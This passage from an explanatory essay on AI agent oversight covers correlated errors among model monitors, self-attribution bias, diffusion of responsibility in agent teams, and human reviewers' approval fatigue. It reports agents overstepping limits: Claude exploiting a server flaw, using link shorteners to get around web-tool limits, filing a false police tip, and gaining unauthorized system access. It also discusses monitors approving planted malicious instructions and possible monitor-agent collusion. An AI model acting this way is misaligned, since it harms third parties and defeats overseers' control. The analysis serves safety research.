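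Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the correlation. If 3 percent of the "correct" answers were wrong, two judges with unrelated 5 percent error rates would appear correlated at about 0.33, because both would usually disagree with the key where it was wrong. Hossain and colleagues added random mistakes to the key and found little change, but they did this with the small models, which make so many errors that a few more hardly affect the correlation. The true correlation between leading models may therefore be lower than 0.56, though it is probably well above zero.

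Adding more monitors also helps less when they are correlated. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

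Kohli checked whether item difficulty explained the panel's shortfall, as Eckhardt and Lee's result would suggest. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among 100 human annotators, explained only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall on this test. Some items may be hard for models but easy for people, in which case a human reviewer could catch errors that another model would miss. However, the answer most annotators gave was treated as correct, and on some items a minority answer may have been reasonable.

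### Judges that go easy on similar models

A monitor that shares an agent's mistakes will tend to approve them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model had got only 41 percent right and the Llama model 51 percent.

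A judge's own errors can produce this effect without any loyalty to similar models. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will approve a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and reject a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong. Judges therefore tend to overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. A monitor checking a more capable agent may raise more false alarms and also face more errors that it cannot recognize.

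*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a checker improves the final answers. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, and 75 percent of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were generally largest when the checker came from another model family, smaller when it was a different model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

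These results seem to support using a monitor from another developer, while those of Hossain and colleagues suggest that changing developers makes little difference. Lu and colleagues had one model check another's work, which is closer to what a monitor does, but used open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues used much stronger models but had them judge text that neither model had written. It would be reasonable to prefer a monitor from another developer when it is equally capable, but not to assume that its errors are independent.

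Asking a model to check its own answer may add little, partly because newer models already do so while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of answers from one recent model family and in 1 to 2 percent of answers from older ones. A second pass by the same model then mostly repeats a check it has already made.

A model may also judge its own action more leniently because of where the action appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action either in a new conversation, as something to review, or as the model's own earlier turn. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own turn. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a planted malicious instruction. Simply telling the model that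 it had written the code had little effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

A developer can easily remedy this bias by starting a new conversation for the monitor, as Anthropic effectively does when it gives the action to a separate model. The bias was strongest when a model had actually just produced the action, so a test with ready-made examples may overstate how well an agent checks itself.

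### Which differences help a monitor

A new conversation removes the influence of the earlier one, but the model still has the same weaknesses. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small models that answered questions about medical images and then checked their own answers. The models accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers. Each was also more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even though it was not told which model had written them.

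The researchers then hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79 percent of cases it made the same or a compatible mistake. Keeping the two answers separate doesn't help if the checker would have made the mistake anyway, as when the same signal misleads a whole crew.

Giving the checker a different task worked better. If two attempts disagreed about where an abnormality was, for example, the system could reduce the disagreement to a narrow question about what was visible on one side of the image. A new copy of the model answered that question without seeing either diagnosis. This caught 24 percent of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted, but also overturned 12 percent of the right ones. Jin and colleagues turned the method into a full procedure that accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best alternative that hid the first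 answer. A conductor could similarly ask what color the lowest light is instead of whether the signal is clear.

Writing the answer in a different form can also reduce shared errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programs into exact logical statements. Some pairs of statements used the same formal language, and others used two languages chosen to encourage different mistakes. Using two languages lowered the rate of identical errors from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on one set of problems and from 10.1 to 5.7 percent on another. This applies, on a small scale, Littlewood and Miller's idea of forcing two teams to use different methods. The reduction is useful, but most of the shared errors remained.

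Anthropic gives the monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands, but withholds the agent's explanations and the files and web pages that the agent has read. An agent that has reasoned its way to a bad decision therefore can't pass that reasoning on to the monitor. A malicious instruction on a web page may mislead the agent, but the monitor never reads it, so the two don't share that cause of failure. When Anthropic restored the withheld material, the monitor did worse on the dangerous actions.

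A monitor shown only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. A monitor also needs facts that the agent may have overlooked, just as a conductor needs a paper bulletin. Anthropic now tells its monitor whether a code repository is public and whether a command is about to erase unsaved work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of test attacks the monitor missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after the company added such context in response to attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

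Developers might also choose a monitor by measuring how differently two models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed them in pairs. Two texts share patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They corrected for how often each character appeared, then tested the models on ten other sets of questions. Shared failures beyond chance were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar (scores of 0.086 and 0.167). How much the answers differed in meaning, as measured by a standard method, had almost no bearing on shared failures.

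This method needs no answer key, so a developer could use it to screen possible monitors. But the link was modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and meaning. They also tested models answering questions, without the tools and instructions that real agents use.

### When nobody in a team checks the whole

Developers sometimes divide a task among several agents, which gives the agents more chances to check the work but also to leave the checking to another agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

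In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient in the test. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

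Teams let more sepsis cases go untreated than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

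The researchers used another model to read the agents' records and check whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of nine agents did these things less often than one agent working alone, even though any of the nine could have done them. Agents tended to stay within their own part of the job, and some that found a problem ignored it or explained it away. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it resembles the social loafing in the Berlin experiments.

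Reviews did not reliably help, whether each programmer had a reviewer, the programmers reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change anyone's code, worked better. The table gives average results for the sepsis task across five models.

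| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

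The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but probably made them more cautious in their own parts. The lead and the document together were the most reliable combination in both programming tasks. A separate ethics lead also helped in a third set of tasks, writing business proposals.

The evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap is good for the sepsis task but weaker for the news task, where the same three behaviors helped explain the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and deliberately gave them conflicting goals. The study is still a useful warning for anyone who adds a monitor without deciding what it is responsible for. A conductor with a clear duty to stop the train is more like the safety lead than one of the reviewers.

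### Why a correlated monitor can still be useful

A monitor can be useful without being independent. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, a monitor that misses 17 percent of the dangerous ones would let through about 1 in every 5,900 actions that is dangerous. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, it would also block about 4 harmless actions in every 1,000. Most of its alarms would then be false, but the agent would usually only have to try again, which is much less disruptive than an unnecessary emergency stop is for a train crew.

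A monitor can also read every action without getting tired. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, researchers planted a dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The monitor blocked 89 percent of 1,053 such commands, while human testers blocked 13.6 percent. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the result, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The result is weaker evidence of how well the monitor catches subtle mistakes that an agent makes by itself, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

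People may respond to a monitor by taking more risks, as they may with extra guards or crew members. If the monitor catches 83 percent of dangerous actions, an agent would have to attempt almost six times as many to cancel the benefit. Anthropic promotes its monitor partly because it lets agents work longer without interruption, so the number of dangerous attempts may well rise. Users also get more work done, which may justify some extra risk.

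People can also read too much into agreement between monitors. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous wrong answer would have been extremely rare. Agreement among several monitors may be a good reason to let an agent continue with a minor task, but a poor reason to let it delete a company's only copy of its data.

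### Shared mistakes and deliberate cooperation

Two models can fail together without either intending to help the other, just as all three engineers at Burlington could misread a signal. Some researchers also worry that an agent might pursue a goal of its own, and that a monitor with the same goal might recognize the agent's actions and deliberately let them pass. This would be closer to Sagan's guard who secretly helps an attacker.

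The studies of correlated errors don't test for deliberate cooperation, since a model answering a multiple-choice question has no other model to protect. A high correlation is therefore not evidence that models are cooperating, and a low one is not strong evidence that they never would, because a model might help another only when it mattered. Khullar and colleagues think the leniency they found probably has different causes from deliberate cooperation, although it can have the same result.

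The two problems also need different tests. To find shared mistakes, researchers can give both models questions with known answers and count how often both are wrong. To look for cooperation, they would need to know whether the monitor had recognized the danger and approved the action anyway. Hiding the agent's identity may not prevent cooperation, since a model might recognize another copy's work by its style. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, models still favored their own errors when the source was hidden, though they may have done so only because they found the same wrong answers convincing.

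## Studies of people who review AI agents

A person who reviews an AI agent did not learn from the same text as the agent, so they should share fewer of its mistakes than a second model does. But if they know only what the agent has reported, a mistake in the report will mislead them too.

### What the reviewer gets to see

Many programming agents show the user each command, such as one that deletes a folder, and wait for the user to approve or refuse it. The command is good evidence because it is exactly what the computer will run, but the reason for it is only the agent's account. If the agent says the folder holds temporary files, a user who wants independent evidence has to open the folder. Users also see one step at a time, so they may approve several commands that look harmless but do damage together.

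Someone can instead review the finished work, such as a proposed change to a program. The reviewer can read and run the code, which provides evidence beyond the agent's description. But it is quicker to rely on the agent's own summary and tests. If the agent misunderstood the request, it has probably written tests for the wrong behavior, and the program will pass them. Two cab displays that draw on one database have the same weakness. A review at the end also comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

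Users can also let the agent run, watch what it does and interrupt if something looks wrong. This is the closest to a conductor's position. The agent's commands, results and commentary often appear faster than a person can read them. If the user leaves the desk, the agent carries on instead of waiting for permission.

Finally, an organization can require two people to agree before it acts on an AI system's output, but if both read the same summary, they are relying on a single source.

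### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Reviewers can miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them. In a 2023 experiment, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked parts, scratches and soldering faults. As in Cymek's letter search, the students uncovered each blurred image a little at a time, so the software could record where they looked and for how long.

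About half of the students worked alone. The others saw marks that a robot arm had supposedly made when it inspected the boards first. The researchers had scripted these marks, which were complete and correct for the first 240 images but left out five defects in the last 80. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2.

The catch rate was therefore about 66 percent, compared with about 85 percent for people with no robot to rely on. The groups were small, and the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the result needs repeating.

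A student with the robot still did much better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, while students working alone found about 80 percent. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, each team ended with about 94 of the 96. The loss was small overall, but it was all in the robot's errors, which the student was there to catch.

The students who followed the robot did not appear to be slacking, unlike the people in the Berlin experiments who checked fewer readings when they had a human partner. Both groups of students uncovered roughly 90 percent of each board and took about the same time, around 19 seconds per image at first and 11 seconds later. Both also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. They cite an earlier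 study in which people opened the information that would have revealed an automated system's error, missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been.

A company would therefore have to judge its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many each one finds, not by how many files they open or how long they spend.

The five unmarked defects were presumably no harder for a person to see than the others, so the experiment measures attention rather than shared blind spots. The robot also gave no reasons for its marks. An AI agent usually explains its work fluently, and a convincing explanation could make a reviewer even less attentive.

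### How often users approve

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reports that they approved 97 percent of these requests. If only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude submitted for approval. Users know better than the agent what they want, and they can check a plan against that. Plans probably also come up less often than commands, so users have more patience for them. The result is still a little surprising, because a plan is entirely the agent's own account, while a command is direct evidence.

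Many users set the agent to skip some or all permission requests. Anthropic attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything once they are running. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

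Habits also differ with experience. According to Blockchain News, which summarized a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to a message.)

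Experienced users may therefore be moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That could be a good use of their attention, but these figures don't show that they catch more errors. A user may interrupt because they have changed their mind. A turn may also last longer when the agent doesn't stop for permission, which leaves more time to interrupt it. People who keep using the product for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, also notes that the default setting required approval for every action, so some of the change may be users adjusting the product to their taste.

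### Who noticed the dangerous command

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands measured error detection more directly, and the monitor did far better than the human testers. The 1,053 testers did paid coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Each saw one dangerous command partway through the session, and approving it did no harm.

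Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may come from which testers reached 50 requests, since people who approve quickly may see more of them. The monitor's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the monitor allowed. The other two figures are calculated by subtraction.

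| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 14.6 percent of the dangerous commands that the monitor also blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 experiments. The testers did make different mistakes from the monitor, but mostly by missing commands that it caught.

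A likely explanation is that some of the commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the model, which is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described for programmers. The correlation between the two sets of misses is only about 0.09, but it is misleadingly low because the testers were much less reliable than the monitor. Adding a tester to the monitor would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

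However, these testers had little reason to care about the code, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read a command more carefully. The testers also lacked a developer's knowledge of what the project needed, so the experiment left out one of the best sources of independent evidence a real user has.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade the severity of any harm in real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged sessions with the monitor.

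These users were presumably working on their own projects, so the result suggests that knowing a project well doesn't make someone a reliable reviewer. But users had often chosen which mode to work in, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sample also leaves out sessions that nobody flagged. The grader was a model and may have missed some of the same harmful actions as the monitor, which would make the monitor look better than it was.

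### A false murder tip and other late discoveries

If nobody reviews an agent's actions at the time, someone has to find the bad ones afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several cases in which Claude acted improperly on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

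ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In it, the model falsely reported seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", had not known about the tip because it had gone to spam and never reached a detective.

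A person asked to approve that form might well have refused, since a tip about a murder is not a routine submission. But Anthropic's instructions could have misled a reviewer too. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A reviewer who only compared the action with the instructions could have approved it. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to think about what the form was for.

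Late discovery was also a problem in more serious cases. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company found those transcripts in August while gathering records to share with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

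Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged ones. Having people review every transcript is impractical at this scale, but when Claude looks for Claude's misconduct, the reviewer may share the weaknesses of the model it is checking.

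The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is mildly reassuring, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The four may also have been easier to recognize than any still undiscovered, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

### The European two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires at least two people to check the results of one high-risk use of AI, remote biometric identification. An example is comparing a face on a security camera with a database to find out who the person is. An organization may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority.

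The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. It also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm. In these areas, the two-person requirement does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

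Under the original law, this requirement would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of system until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The amended law gives the date now in force.

"Separately" rules out a single decision that two people sign together, but the article doesn't explicitly bar the second person from seeing the first one's answer or require the two to use different evidence. An introductory passage of the Act, which helps to interpret the rule, adds that both people may come from the same organization and that one may be the system's operator. It also suggests that an automatic record of the two verifications could be enough. Like a second nurse's signature, such a record doesn't prove an independent check, because it can show that two people pressed a button at different times but not how carefully either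 of them looked.

Even if neither person sees the other's answer, both know that the system has proposed a match. A hospital would call this a primed check. The system also picks out faces that closely resemble the one on camera, so its false matches will often be people who look alike. Suppose that 80 percent of false matches are easy to spot, and a reviewer wrongly confirms 5 percent of them. The other 20 percent are close lookalikes, and a reviewer wrongly confirms 80 percent of those. On average, one reviewer confirms 20 percent of false matches. Two reviewers with unrelated errors would both confirm 4 percent, but here they both confirm 13 percent:

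0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13

The second person still helps in this example, but much less than the rule's wording might suggest. Giving the two reviewers different evidence would help more. One could compare the faces while the other checked whether the identified person was known to be elsewhere at the time. An organization could also show a reviewer several similar faces without revealing which one the system had chosen.

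Having reviewers answer separately may not prevent loafing either. Cymek found no loafing in her blinded experiment, but the less experienced nurses in Westbrook's trial seem to have loafed. Biometric reviewers who see many matches a day could behave like Cymek's participants or like those nurses.

### Choosing what people review

The best reason to ask the user is that they know what they wanted. When Anthropic's monitor failed, it was mostly because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. A second model from another company would also have to infer this, while the user can state it directly.

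One way to save the user's time is to show them only the actions that the monitor blocks. At the monitor's false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, 10,000 ordinary actions would produce about 40 questions, few enough for someone to read with care. But the user could then correct only the monitor's false alarms, because they would never see the dangerous actions it allows.

Checking a random sample of the allowed actions doesn't help much either. If 1 in 5,900 of them is dangerous, as in the earlier example, someone who reads 100 has less than a 2 percent chance of seeing one. Only a very large sample can help estimate how often the monitor fails.

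It makes more sense to choose actions for human review by their consequences. An agent could always ask before it deletes data, spends money or publishes something, whatever the monitor concludes. Despite its testers' poor results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if such requests are rare enough for people to take them seriously, but rarity alone may not be enough, since the testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

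The way the agent asks probably matters as well. Before a deletion, ordinary software could list the files to be deleted, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. The user could read the list before the agent's reasons. Companies could also plant an occasional fake command, as Anthropic did in its study, and tell each reviewer whether they caught it. In the Berlin experiments, people who expected individual feedback checked more, though nobody seems to have tested whether this works for people who approve an agent's commands all day.

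Specific questions are easier to answer well. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A monitor blocked the attempt and prompted the user to choose what to do next. To answer, the user only needed to know whether the report was meant to be public, and did not have to follow Claude's reasoning.
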